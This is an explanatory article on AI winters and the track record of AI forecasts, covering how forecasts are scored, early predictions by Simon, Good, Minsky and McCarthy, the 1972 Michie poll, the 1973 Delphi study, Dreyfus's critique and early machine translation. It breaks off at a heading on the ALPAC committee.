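# AI winters and the forecasting of progress in robotics and AI

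## What an AI winter is and how forecasts are scored

An AI winter is a sustained fall in funding for and confidence in artificial intelligence research after expectations have gone unmet. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make computers do things that take intelligence when people do them, such as translating a text or planning a route. Robotics adds a body that has to work in the physical world. AI got its name in the proposal for a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, and some of its founders soon predicted publicly that machines would match people within a couple of decades, which did not happen. Funding and enthusiasm have risen and fallen since then, most clearly in the 1980s, when companies and governments spent heavily on AI and then largely stopped. The term "AI winter", an analogy with nuclear winter, became known through a 1984 conference panel. Since about 2012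 the field has been in the largest boom of its history.

An AI winter follows from expectations, so describing one partly means describing forecasts. Someone predicted that a machine would soon do a certain thing, a funder believed it, and the machine did not do it. Judging such an episode requires care in establishing what declined and exactly what the forecaster said.

### What falls in a winter

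Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, define an AI winter as a period of reduced funding, interest and progress. Including progress is awkward, because whether it slows when funding and interest fall should be checked rather than settled by definition. At least four quantities can fall: research funding, the number of researchers and papers, public attention, and technical progress. They have often moved separately.

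AI funding comes from many governments and companies, which do not all cut it at once. In "How the AI Boom Went Bust" (*Communications of the ACM*), the historian Thomas Haigh describes a collapse of AI in the United States and Britain at the end of the 1980s, but adds that funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

Paper counts hardly show the AI winters. *Do PageRank-based author rankings outperform simple citation counts?* (2015) reports that AI papers in the Web of Science database grew gradually from a few dozen a year in the 1960s to almost 17,000 in 2006. *A brief network analysis of Artificial Intelligence publication* (2013), a minor preprint, fits an exponential curve closely to the AI papers in the database of the engineers' society IEEE. The close fit is weaker evidence of steady growth than it looks, because recent years hold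 most of the papers and so dominate a fit to raw counts. A dip around 1975 would barely show. Software engineering and computing theory grew in much the same way, which suggests that AI's growth was partly due to the growth of computer science. The Web of Science counts also drop steeply after 2006, apparently mainly because the database stopped indexing the "Lecture Notes" book series, and this drop could be mistaken for a winter.

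Haigh writes in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM) that attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its low around 1999 and fully recovered in the early 2010s. Attendance therefore fell through the 1990s even as researchers published more and more AI papers.

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) probably has the best data series on public attention to AI. They searched more than three million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016, extracted some 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots, and paid three people to rate each paragraph for relevance and optimism. The share of articles discussing AI fell from 1987, reached its low in 1995 and rose sharply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period, so reporters seem to have lost interest in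 AI more than they turned against it. The slump lasted longer in books. In Google's word counts, which Haigh uses, mentions of AI in 2010 were less than a third of their peak and still falling.

Technical progress is the hardest of the four to measure, but it was rather good during the slump years. In 1988 Judea Pearl published his book on Bayesian networks, which let a program revise its degree of belief in a statement as observations come in. In 1984 IBM had a speech recogniser with a 5,000-word vocabulary that needed a mainframe running overnight to process each sentence. By the end of the 1990s, Haigh recounts, an ordinary home computer could take continuous dictation using the same statistical approach. Little of this restored AI's reputation, partly because the researchers often did not call their work AI. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, lists this avoidance of the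 name as a symptom of a winter, along with cancelled pilot projects and vanishing grants. Because of it, any measure based on counting the words "artificial intelligence" will exaggerate the decline.

### Which periods count

The usual dates are 1974 to 1980 for the first AI winter and about 1987 into the 1990s for the second. Senator gives nearly the same dates. *Historical Evolution of Artificial Intelligence* (Delipetrev, Tsinaraki and Kostić, 2020), a report for the European Commission, refers more loosely to winters in the 1970s and the 1990s.

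Historians do not agree on this list. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh argues that the first winter did not happen and that the second lasted two decades. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen combined 16 published charts of AI's ups and downs on a single scale from −10 to +10. The combined chart shows a winter from 1995 to 2010, beginning at about the time Senator says it ended. The charts mostly show how the period felt to the people who drew them, so the exact years matter little. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen object that none of the charts include the Semantic Web, a project to publish web content in a form that programs could reason about, even though work on it boomed in those years. Much of the disagreement over dates seems to arise because people track different quantities.

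### Symbolic AI, neural networks and the combinatorial explosion

Two approaches to building AI have gone in and out of favour, sometimes at different times. During the boom of the early 1980s, the main textbooks left one of them out.

Symbolic AI, the dominant approach from the 1950s to the 1980s, applies written rules and logic to symbols. A programmer might enter the fact that block A sits on block B, add the rule that a robot hand can lift any block with nothing on top of it, and set the goal of having B on A. The program then tries sequences of permitted actions until one reaches the goal. Expert systems, the commercial products of the 1980s, apply hundreds or thousands of if-then rules that their builders took from human specialists in a narrow field. A person can read such rules and follow each step, but somebody has to write down everything the program needs to know, which is a great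 deal. Haigh remembers two sentences from his student days, "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana". A reader can tell that "flies" is a verb in the first and part of a noun in the second only by knowing that fruit flies exist and time flies don't.

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Training on examples adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, so nobody has to write the rules by hand. Frank Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron, a physical machine built in the late 1950s, took its input from a crude 400-pixel camera, passed it through 512 adjustable weights and gave its answer on eight outputs. During training, the machine adjusted the weights so that its answers fitted the sample pictures better. With a single layer of weights, it could learn only a limited range of patterns. Extra layers remove that limit but make it harder to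 tell which connections caused an error at the output. Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made widely known in 1986, deals with this by working backwards from the output to calculate how much a small change in each weight would change the error. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The method needs many examples and a lot of computing power, both of which were scarce for decades.

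Symbolic programs had a different problem, the combinatorial explosion, which is the exponential growth in the number of possibilities a program must search as a problem gets larger. In chess, a player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. Looking two moves ahead, one by each side, therefore means checking 35 × 35, or 1,225, sequences of moves, though some lead to the same position. Looking six moves ahead means checking 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion. A computer that checks a million sequences a second would take about half an hour to search six moves ahead, but more than 100,000 years to search twelve. Even a machine a thousand times as fast could search just under two moves further in the same time. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, estimated the number of possible games at around 10¹²⁰, assuming roughly a thousand possibilities for each pair of moves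 and forty pairs per game.

The remedy is to search less. Shannon distinguished a program that examines every line of play from one that drops unpromising lines early. Later methods skip lines that cannot affect the result, which can at best double the search depth for the same effort. With fast machines, that was eventually enough for chess. But chess has fixed rules and a complete list of legal moves, and a robot in a kitchen has neither. AI researchers at MIT in the 1970s responded by writing programs for a much simpler setting, a simulated table with a few coloured blocks on it. These programs worked, but they were poor evidence about anything larger, because the difficulty does not grow in proportion to the size of the problem. Someone watching a demonstration, in which a system is shown working under chosen conditions, could easily miss that.

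### What makes a forecast testable

A forecast needs a defined event and a date to be marked right or wrong, and a probability as well to be scored properly. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, looked into the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead, but learned less than it had hoped, largely because so few of them met these conditions.

Two of its examples show the difference. One forecast, from 1972, was that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, which anybody can check. Another, from 1964, was that by 2000 automation would have advanced "from many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". That one couldn't be settled even when 2000 came, because it didn't specify how many services count as "many", or whether a machine would qualify if it did well on IQ tests and could do nothing else. Neither forecast, as listed, has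 a probability attached, which also makes the forecaster harder to judge. A forecaster who turns out right half the time has done fine if he gave every forecast a 50% probability, and badly if he gave every one 90%.

The carbon dioxide forecast got the direction right but the date wrong. The concentration was about 370 parts per million in 2000 and reached 380 about five years later. Other forecasts fail because what they predict is impossible, and on the day the deadline passes, the two kinds of failure look the same. A missed deadline in AI is therefore only weak evidence that the goal is out of reach, though that evidence strengthens slowly as more time and effort bring no result. Forecasts of "never" have the opposite weakness, since a single success refutes them but no passing date can prove them right.

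A forecast has not failed until its deadline passes, even if it looks implausible. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' political forecasts over horizons of up to 25 years. None of the 25-year forecasts had come due when he published his main results in 2005, and according to Open Philanthropy the last of them do so only in 2026. Counting failures before all the deadlines have passed also skews the record. Suppose that in 1970 one researcher predicts a machine will do some job by 1980, and another predicts it will happen by 2040. If no machine can do the job yet, the first forecast has failed and the second is still open. The failures counted so far come from the people who chose early deadlines, which makes forecasters as a group look rasher than they were.

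### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. A forecaster who gives 80% to each of a hundred events is well calibrated if about 80 of them happen, and overconfident if only 60 do. A single event is not enough to judge calibration. A person can be well calibrated without any knowledge, for example by saying "50% heads" before every toss of a fair coin.

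The Brier score grades each forecast separately, and one then averages over many. It is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

The Brier score of a forecast is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so an average above 0.25 is worse than giving that answer every time. Squaring heavily penalizes confident errors, so a 99% forecast scores about 0.98 if the event does not happen.

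The score also gives forecasters no reason to shade their answers. If an event really has probability q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when p equals q. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule, and Open Philanthropy found that some studies of long-range forecasting had not used one. The second term depends only on the question. It is largest for a toss-up and close to zero for a near-certainty, so a forecaster may have a good average only because the questions were easy. Scores therefore need to be compared with a baseline, such as a simple extrapolation of the existing trend or a poll of educated laypeople at the time, but long-range forecasts seldom come with one.

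### The outside view

Forecasters can estimate probabilities by taking the outside view, which means basing a forecast on how often similar predictions or projects succeeded rather than on the details of the case. The set of past cases treated as similar enough is the reference class. Suppose a company says that it will sell a household robot within three years. Before studying its prototype, engineers and bank balance, a forecaster taking the outside view asks how many companies that made such an announcement delivered on time. If 2 out of 20 did (the numbers are invented), the estimate starts at 10%, and the forecaster moves it only if the prototype is impressive enough to justify the change. Open Philanthropy says that a base rate of this kind is often the best place to start.

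The method's weakness is that it provides no rule for choosing the class. To estimate the chance that an AI boom ends in a winter, one could count the earlier AI booms, usually said to number two. One could also count technology booms in general, including the internet, which in Senator's judgement did transform the world despite the hype of the late 1990s. Because the first class has only two cases, the dispute over whether the 1970s were a winter can change the estimate from 100% to 50%.

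## What AI researchers predicted between 1956 and 1973

The founders of AI made most of their famous predictions in the fifteen years or so after the Dartmouth workshop. Later writers have tended to quote these predictions from one another, and some of the quotations have lost a qualifying sentence. In a report for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of them to the original texts. He thinks that AI hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people commonly exaggerate the hype in some of the best-known predictions. A 1972 poll suggests that many other researchers did not share the founders' optimism.

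### Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had prepared the talk with his colleague Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They distinguished well-structured problems, which can be stated in numbers and solved by a known procedure, from ill-structured ones, such as drafting a sick-leave policy. Executives mostly faced ill-structured problems, and computers had rarely been used on these. Simon and Newell thought this would soon change because programs had begun to use heuristics, rules of thumb that shorten a search without guaranteeing an answer.

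Allen Newell and Herbert Simon admitted that working examples were "still very few". One program had learned to tell the letter A from O. A program they wrote with J. C. Shaw found proofs of mathematical theorems. Another played a fair game of checkers, and a computer at the University of Illinois composed counterpoint. Based on these examples, Simon made four predictions for the next ten years. The economics blog Conversable Economist reprints them in *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020).

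In a 1957 speech, Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion by 1967, unless the rules barred it. No computer has ever held the title, which Simon's exception allows for, but IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A chess expert quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's article *Herbert Simon* remembered laughing at the prediction, because he had read about the chess program on which Simon based it and knew too much about chess to take it seriously.

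Simon also expected a computer to discover and prove an important new theorem. When this came true depends on how important the theorem has to be. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s but little known outside the field. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, is much better known. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of it that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it the next day in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis". The theorem is clearly important, but Alpöge guided the approach, so a strict reader could still deny that the computer did it alone.

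Simon predicted that critics would accept music composed by a computer as having considerable aesthetic value. He did not say which critics, or how many, so nobody can date the prediction's fulfillment. In the 1990s, David Cope's program wrote pieces that some listeners took for Bach. The fourth prediction, that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements about programs, has failed. Psychologists borrowed much vocabulary from computing, but most of their theories are still verbal or statistical.

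None of the four predictions came true by 1967. At least one came true decades later, and one looks no closer now. Computers eventually became able to do what the chess and theorem predictions described, but it took much longer than predicted.

### "Any work that a man can do"

In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". Many writers date the prediction to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book, which moves the deadline from 1980 to 1985, but it had not come true by either year.

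Simon's prediction begins with the word "Technologically", and the next sentence, which people seldom quote, begins with "Economically". Simon then argued that comparative advantage would decide which jobs went to machines and which to people. Suppose a machine can do as much bookkeeping as fifty clerks but only as much digging as two labourers. As long as machines are scarce, their owner gains most by using them for bookkeeping and leaving the digging to people, even though the machine is better at both. Simon expected people to keep jobs that involve flexible work in rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, as well as some problem-solving and face-to-face service.

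Muehlhauser thinks this passage makes it less clear that Simon was talking about human-level AI. That seems only half right, because comparative advantage limits which jobs machines will take but not what they can do. The passage therefore leaves Simon's claim about ability unchanged, and that claim is still false in 2026, most obviously for physical work. His list of the jobs that would stay human has held up much better, at least for work in rough surroundings.

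### Good's dates and Minsky's

I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, gave more dates than anyone else. In 1959 he guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5 (between 1972 and 1989). His guess was conditional on someone building one within 100 years, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he predicted a date of 1978 and a cost of 10^8.7 dollars (about $500 million), give or take a factor of ten.

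Good argued in 1962 that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would then cost many times more, and one with the potential of a baby Newton only slightly more than that. He expected that people could educate this last machine and ask it to design a better one, and that science would then advance explosively. In 1965 he used the term "ultraintelligent machine" for one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity, and he thought it more probable than not that one would be built before 2000. Good (1970) proposed founding an association to deal with the dangers. By then he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years.

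All of these dates have passed except the one set by the hundred-year condition from 1959, which runs until 2059. No machine in 2026 fits the 1965 definition. Good gave ranges, unlike most of the others, but they were too narrow. His central date moved sixteen years later between 1962 and 1970.

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded AI research at MIT, was vaguer. In 1961 he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within "our lifetime". Because he said "may", the statement could not be proved wrong. Without that word it would have failed, since Minsky, then 33, died in 2016. In 1967 he wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain outside the machine's realm, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 or 30 years, the deadline fell in the 1990s, when no program could hold a sensible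 conversation on an arbitrary subject. The claim about compartments of intellect looks much closer to true in 2026, about a generation late. People still disagree about whether the problem is substantially solved.

### The "three to eight years" quotation

The most extreme forecast of the period was attributed to Minsky, who probably never made it. In November 1970 *Life* magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and it would reach genius level after educating itself for a few months.

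Minsky denied saying this. Two histories of AI that Muehlhauser cites report that Minsky protested in writing when the article appeared, though Muehlhauser did not find a copy of the protest. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky called the quotation "made up". The interview alone would be weak evidence, because the forecast had become an embarrassment in the 27 years since the article, but a protest made at the time counts for more.

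There are other reasons to doubt Darrach's reporting. He spelled the robot's name "Shaky" and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He described Shakey hurrying from office to office, whereas Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, recalled that the team was changing computers throughout Darrach's visits and never demonstrated anything. Darrach also wrote that a suitably equipped Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth, but according to the historian Daniel Crevier, the robot could barely get down a straight corridor.

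Minsky may still have said something of the kind. But only three years earlier he had written of a generation, and it would take better evidence than Darrach's article to show that he had shortened his forecast to three years. The same doubt applies to the other researchers in the article, who supposedly thought Minsky a little wishful and predicted fifteen years, because Darrach is the only source for their views too. People who quote the article often leave them out.

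### McCarthy's range and the Levy bet

John McCarthy, who had organised the Dartmouth workshop, seems to have begun as an optimist. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. In 1977 McCarthy told a reporter that it would take "five to 500 years". He said the work needed conceptual breakthroughs, and estimated the requirement as "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. A year later he gave the same range of years for domestic robots.

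Minsky later said that a version of this line, "four to four hundred years", summed up his own view around 1970. Muehlhauser found no trace of it before 1977, so it may reflect lessons that both men learned between those dates. The forecast is nearly impossible to score, because its range runs from 1982 to 2477 and McCarthy did not say how likely he thought any part of it was. Unlike most of the forecasts that gave dates, though, it came with a reason for the uncertainty, which is that if progress depends on a missing idea, nobody can predict when someone will have it.

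At a party in Edinburgh in 1968, McCarthy lost a game of chess to David Levy, the Scottish champion, and remarked that a program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet on it. Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, joined McCarthy's side, as did Seymour Papert of MIT and others later, until the stakes reached £1,250. The forecast was unusually well formed because it had a named opponent, a deadline and money at stake. The bet was at even money, so those who took McCarthy's side should have thought they had at least a one-in-two chance of winning.

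Levy won the bet in 1978, when he beat Chess 4.7, the leading program of the day, in a match in Toronto, losing one game. In 1989 Deep Thought beat him four games to nil. The AI researchers had expected a program to beat him within ten years, and it took 21. Their forecast was off by much less than Simon's, perhaps because an international master is much easier to beat than a world champion.

### Researchers who expected a longer wait

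Most early AI publications contain no dated predictions. Researchers who thought the goal was far off had less reason to write about it, so the surviving quotations probably lean towards optimism.

A few researchers were more doubtful. In a 1960 paper, J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist, cited an Air Force study group that did not expect machines alone to do much thinking of military significance before 1980. He wanted people and computers to work closely together until machines could do such thinking alone, which he said might take ten years or 500. Claude Shannon wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. He expected remarkable advances from heuristic programs within ten or twenty years, but nothing spectacular from simulated nerve nets in that time.

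At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, the sceptical head of research at Bell Labs. Minsky offered to bet that the IBM 704, a computer from 1954, could read printed letters faster than a person if it were programmed properly. He also thought it possible, though he doubted it, that the same machine with more memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas. Pierce, who said he was not an expert on computers, answered, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" He was not persuaded.

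### Michie's poll of 1972

A poll avoids some of the bias in published quotations because it includes people who would never have volunteered a date. In 1973 Michie reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, who were asked when computing systems would show intelligence at the adult human level. Muehlhauser gives the results as 27% within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50 years (the total is 101% because of rounding). Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were.

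The middle respondent therefore falls in the 20-to-50-year group. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, takes the median as 50 years, or 2022, but notes that the form apparently offered only five options, so someone who expected 35 years might have ticked 50. If the answers in that group were spread evenly, the median would be about 42 years, or 2014. Neither median is more optimistic than most of the later surveys Grace uses for comparison, where the typical answer was 30 to 40 years.

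The 27% who predicted human-level machines by 1992 were wrong, as were the 32% who predicted them by 2022. The largest group, the 42%, were right that it would take more than fifty years, though this was the easiest answer to get right because it had no upper limit and included "never". Still, the field as a whole was not promising human-level machines by 1980. Grace points out that the 63 people who answered this question far outnumber the eleven other forecasts from before 1980 in the main collection of published predictions.

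These respondents had hindsight that Simon lacked in 1957. They answered sixteen years after Dartmouth, when his deadline for a computer to become world chess champion had passed. The poll is weak evidence of what the same people would have answered in 1960. It also included a question about the risk of intelligent machines taking over human affairs. According to AI Impacts in *Michie Survey*, about half of those who replied thought the risk negligible and most of the rest thought it substantial.

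### The Delphi study of 1973

Particular products might be easier to forecast than human-level AI, which is a vague target. In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) asked AI experts when hypothetical products would exist as prototypes and when they would reach the market. They used a Delphi study, in which experts make forecasts, see the group's answers and then revise their own. Their article in IEEE Spectrum (1974) reports that 41 experts took part and the list had 21 products. It gives expected prototype dates for nine of them, which are compared here with what happened.

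| Product | Prototype expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robot that uses sight and touch to inspect and assemble | about 1980 | Prototypes with simple vision came on time; robots still cannot do assembly work in general |
| Automatic identification by voice, fingerprint or face | late 1970s | Fingerprint matching came roughly on time, dependable face recognition in the 2010s |
| Universal game player that learns a new game as a person would | 1980 | AlphaZero mastered chess, Go and shogi from their rules in 2017 |
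| Order taker that answers spoken questions | about 1980 | Limited telephone systems in the 1990s, free conversation in the 2020s |
| Automatic diagnostician that takes data directly from patients | about 1980 | Programs of the 1970s relied on doctors to enter findings; patients' symptom checkers spread in the 2010s |
| Robot tutor close to a human teacher | early 1980s | Tutors for narrow subjects in the 1980s, open-ended ones in the 2020s |
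| Automated intelligence system that monitors incoming data and draws inferences | early 1980s | Narrow systems early, general ones in the 2020s |
| Talking typewriter as accurate as a human typist | mid-1980s | Home dictation in the late 1990s, accuracy near that of human transcribers around 2016 |
| Computer-controlled artificial hearts, livers and lungs | mid-1980s | Surgeons implanted a permanent artificial heart in 1982; no comparable liver or lung exists |

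The experts' predictions were most accurate where a limited version would count. A prototype only has to be a demonstration, so a robot arm that uses a camera to find a part on a conveyor belt qualifies. Where the description required human performance, as with the typewriter, the game player and the tutor, the predicted dates were about thirty or forty years too early. This error is roughly as large as Simon's on chess, although the group was larger and had sixteen more years of experience.

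The nine products in the table do not include the robots that people now argue about. Mobile robots, self-driving cars and household robots were on the longer list, according to a summary of the 1973 paper by the law firm Aird & Berlis, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society*. A workshop of engineers, also working from 21 products, agreed that the nine and four more were likely to be available within 15 years. The four were an inquiry system, a personal biological model, a weather analyst and a hybrid of machine and animal. The thirteen did not include driving or housework, which the engineers presumably, and correctly, thought were harder.

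Firschein and colleagues knew some of the weaknesses of their method. The best experts tended to rate their own expertise modestly while novices inflated theirs, so the ratings bunched in the middle and were little use for weighting the answers. They also noticed a tendency to overestimate the near future and underestimate the more distant one. In IEEE Spectrum they listed unsolved problems, including how a program could choose a good way to represent a problem and how it could work out what the word "it" refers to. In their example, a car runs over a toy in a driveway, and "it" refers at one point to the toy and at another to the driveway, which needs repaving. People can tell which is meant because they know about toys and driveways. Firschein and colleagues still published dates within ten or twelve years for products that depended on solving these problems.

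### Dreyfus and the first-step fallacy

The same article repeats a critic's complaint that AI researchers resemble a man who climbs a tree and believes he has solved part of the problem of reaching the moon. By 1982 a writer in *Fortune* was calling this mistake the "first-step fallacy", the belief that anyone who gets a simple program to work is on the way to a useful machine with real intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had made the fullest case against this belief in 1965.

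The RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California, hired Dreyfus as a consultant to evaluate the AI program that Newell and Simon led (Brey, 2001). He got the job through his brother, who worked there. Dreyfus concluded that Newell and Simon had shown computers could solve specific problems, but had given no evidence of insight into intelligence itself. He titled his report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965). The title compares AI researchers to alchemists, who had early successes but were on the wrong path.

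The founders' optimism, in his view, rested on the belief that intelligent activities "differ only in their degree of complexity". If that were true, a program that proves easy theorems would need only more rules and a faster machine to prove hard ones, and then to translate Russian. Dreyfus denied it, because he thought people rely on three kinds of information processing that step-by-step programs leave out:

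- Fringe consciousness is awareness of things one is not attending to. A chess player senses that one side of the board looks weak and starts there, without first counting through the other moves.
- Essence/accident discrimination means seeing which features of a problem matter before working on it. A program without it has to try them all.
- Ambiguity tolerance lets a listener take the right meaning from the situation without spelling out every possible meaning and ruling out the rest.

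He then sorted intelligent activity into four areas. Two of them, roughly learning by association and simple formal problems such as noughts and crosses, need none of these abilities, so computers could handle them. The other two, which include high-level chess and Go, ordinary language and the recognition of varied patterns, do need them. All the early successes came from the first two areas, so progress there gave no reason to expect progress in the others. The combinatorial explosion fits this account, since a program that cannot identify in advance what matters has to search through the possibilities.

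Dreyfus was largely right about the programs he was writing about. Written rules never produced general competence in language or vision, and they had difficulty where he said they would. Muehlhauser had expected to find Dreyfus's report unpersuasive, but he was impressed and judged its criticisms mostly correct, for roughly the right reasons.

Dreyfus went further, writing that significant progress in the two hard areas must await "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only prototype. Later digital computers refuted this. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess by searching enormous numbers of positions, without anything like a sense of where the board looked weak, and the neural networks that now handle Go and ordinary language also run on digital hardware. A defender can reply that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one running hand-written rules,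 and that networks that learn from examples are a different sort of program. On that reading, he was right that a different method was needed but careless in describing it as a different machine. Shannon had made a similar but more careful suggestion in 1961. He thought that pattern recognition and translation might need a computer in which groups of components perform a function together and no single component has an easily described job, which is a fair description of a neural network.

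AI researchers mostly ignored Dreyfus's report or attacked it. Newell and Simon criticised it vigorously. The longest reply was Papert's 1968 memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies*. Papert accused Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine an algorithm as evidence that none could exist, and found his explanation of why machines could play checkers but not chess entirely muddled. Papert was right about chess. He also mentioned in passing that people had told him not to bother defending Simon, since others in the field really had made false claims about their achievements.

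Dreyfus had reported that a ten-year-old beat an early chess program by Newell, Shaw and Simon. In 1967 he played Mac Hack, a new program from MIT, and lost. AI researchers greatly enjoyed his defeat, but it provided little evidence about whether he was right on language or vision.

It is harder to say how much credit Dreyfus deserves as a forecaster. One reader of *AI prediction case study 2*, an online analysis of the report, called him a "baseline predictor", someone who always gives the same answer and so has nothing to teach. A critic who says "not yet" every year will be right nearly every year until the machine arrives. Dreyfus did more, because he named the tasks that would be hard and explained why. But the first-step argument gave no way to identify which first steps were false. In 1965 Rosenblatt's Perceptron seemed at least as far from machine intelligence as any theorem prover,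 yet the systems that eventually learned to use language descend from it.

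## Machine translation and neural networks lose their funding, 1954 to 1970

Machine translation and neural networks both lost most of their American funding in the 1960s, before anyone spoke of an AI winter. In each field, the trouble started before the publication that popular histories usually blame, a 1966 committee report for translation and a 1969 mathematics book for neural networks. The goals of both fields turned out to be reachable, though reaching them took decades and methods that hardly existed at the time.

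### The Georgetown-IBM demonstration

On 7 January 1954, a computer at IBM's headquarters in New York translated Russian sentences into English while journalists watched. Leon Dostert, who ran the language institute at Georgetown University, had arranged the demonstration with IBM. The operator, who knew no Russian, punched the sentences onto cards. The *New York Times* reported the demonstration on its front page the next day.

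In *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, Hutchins reconstructs how the program worked. Its dictionary had 250 entries for words, stems and endings, each with at most two English equivalents. Six rules chose between the two and decided whether to swap neighbouring words. The stem *ugl-*, for example, can mean "coal" or "angle". A code number on the stem made the program check the entry for the ending. The ending *-a* carried the code for the second equivalent, so *ugla* became "angle", while *uglya* became "coal". For *ugla*, the program then translated the ending as "of" and put it in front, which gave "of angle".

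The dictionary did not mark words as nouns or verbs, and the rules rarely used any context beyond the neighbouring word. Dostert and the linguist Paul Garvin chose about sixty sentences that fit these limits. None contained a negative, a question or a subordinate clause. Most were short statements about chemistry, such as "Iron is obtained out of ore". With a bigger dictionary, the program could have translated more sentences of the same pattern. It could translate the sentences on general subjects, which newspapers preferred to quote, only because Garvin had written codes for those particular sentences.

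Dostert called the demonstration a "Kitty Hawk", after the site of the Wright brothers' first flight, and said that nobody could yet put in a Russian book and get out an English one. But he also forecast that in "five, perhaps three, years" electronic translation might well be achieved in important areas of several languages. He expected 100 rules to be enough for 20,000 words, which was eighty times the demonstration's vocabulary with only about seventeen times as many rules. The demonstration did not support such a ratio, because Garvin had fitted the words and the rules to each other. Plumb (1954), in *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, told *New York Times* readers that there were "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words the machine could store. This was roughly true, but the main difficulty in translation was not storing words.

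The demonstration brought in money for a large project at Georgetown. The CIA, whose director was a friend of Dostert's, paid for most of it, at first through the National Science Foundation. The new team studied the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned it.

### Bar-Hillel's box and pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel joined MIT in 1951 as the first person appointed to study machine translation, and he came to think that the field had the wrong goal. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) gave the example of Little John, who is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. "The box was in the pen." If "pen" can mean only a writing tool or an enclosure for small children, every reader picks the enclosure, because everyone knows roughly how big toy boxes, writing pens and playpens are. Dictionaries and grammars do not contain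 this information.

Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research, had assumed that enough of the surrounding words would determine the meaning of any word. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true only for intelligent readers. Nothing in the story mentions size, so more of its text would not help a program that lacks information about the sizes.

Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually replied that the machine could be given the knowledge. He called this "utterly chimerical", because the machine would need a universal encyclopedia and the facts people know are in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for getting a machine to do the same.

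Bar-Hillel also warned against judging progress by how much ambiguity a program had removed. A Russian sentence of twenty words might have tens of thousands of possible English renderings. A program that leaves only four words undecided, with three options each, reduces these to 3⁴, or 81, and seems nearly finished. He expected the remaining choices to take many times the effort of the earlier ones, and a few to be impossible to resolve.

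Bar-Hillel was right that good translation needs knowledge of the world. He was wrong to claim that no "existing or imaginable program" could pick the right meaning of "pen", apparently because he could only imagine people supplying the facts by hand. Bar-Hillel (1962) repeated the forecast in a stronger form, writing that the quality of fully automatic translation would "never approach" that of qualified human translators. His practical advice, that computers should produce drafts for human editors, was better. He thought the field had neglected this while it waited for full automation.

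### What the ALPAC committee measured

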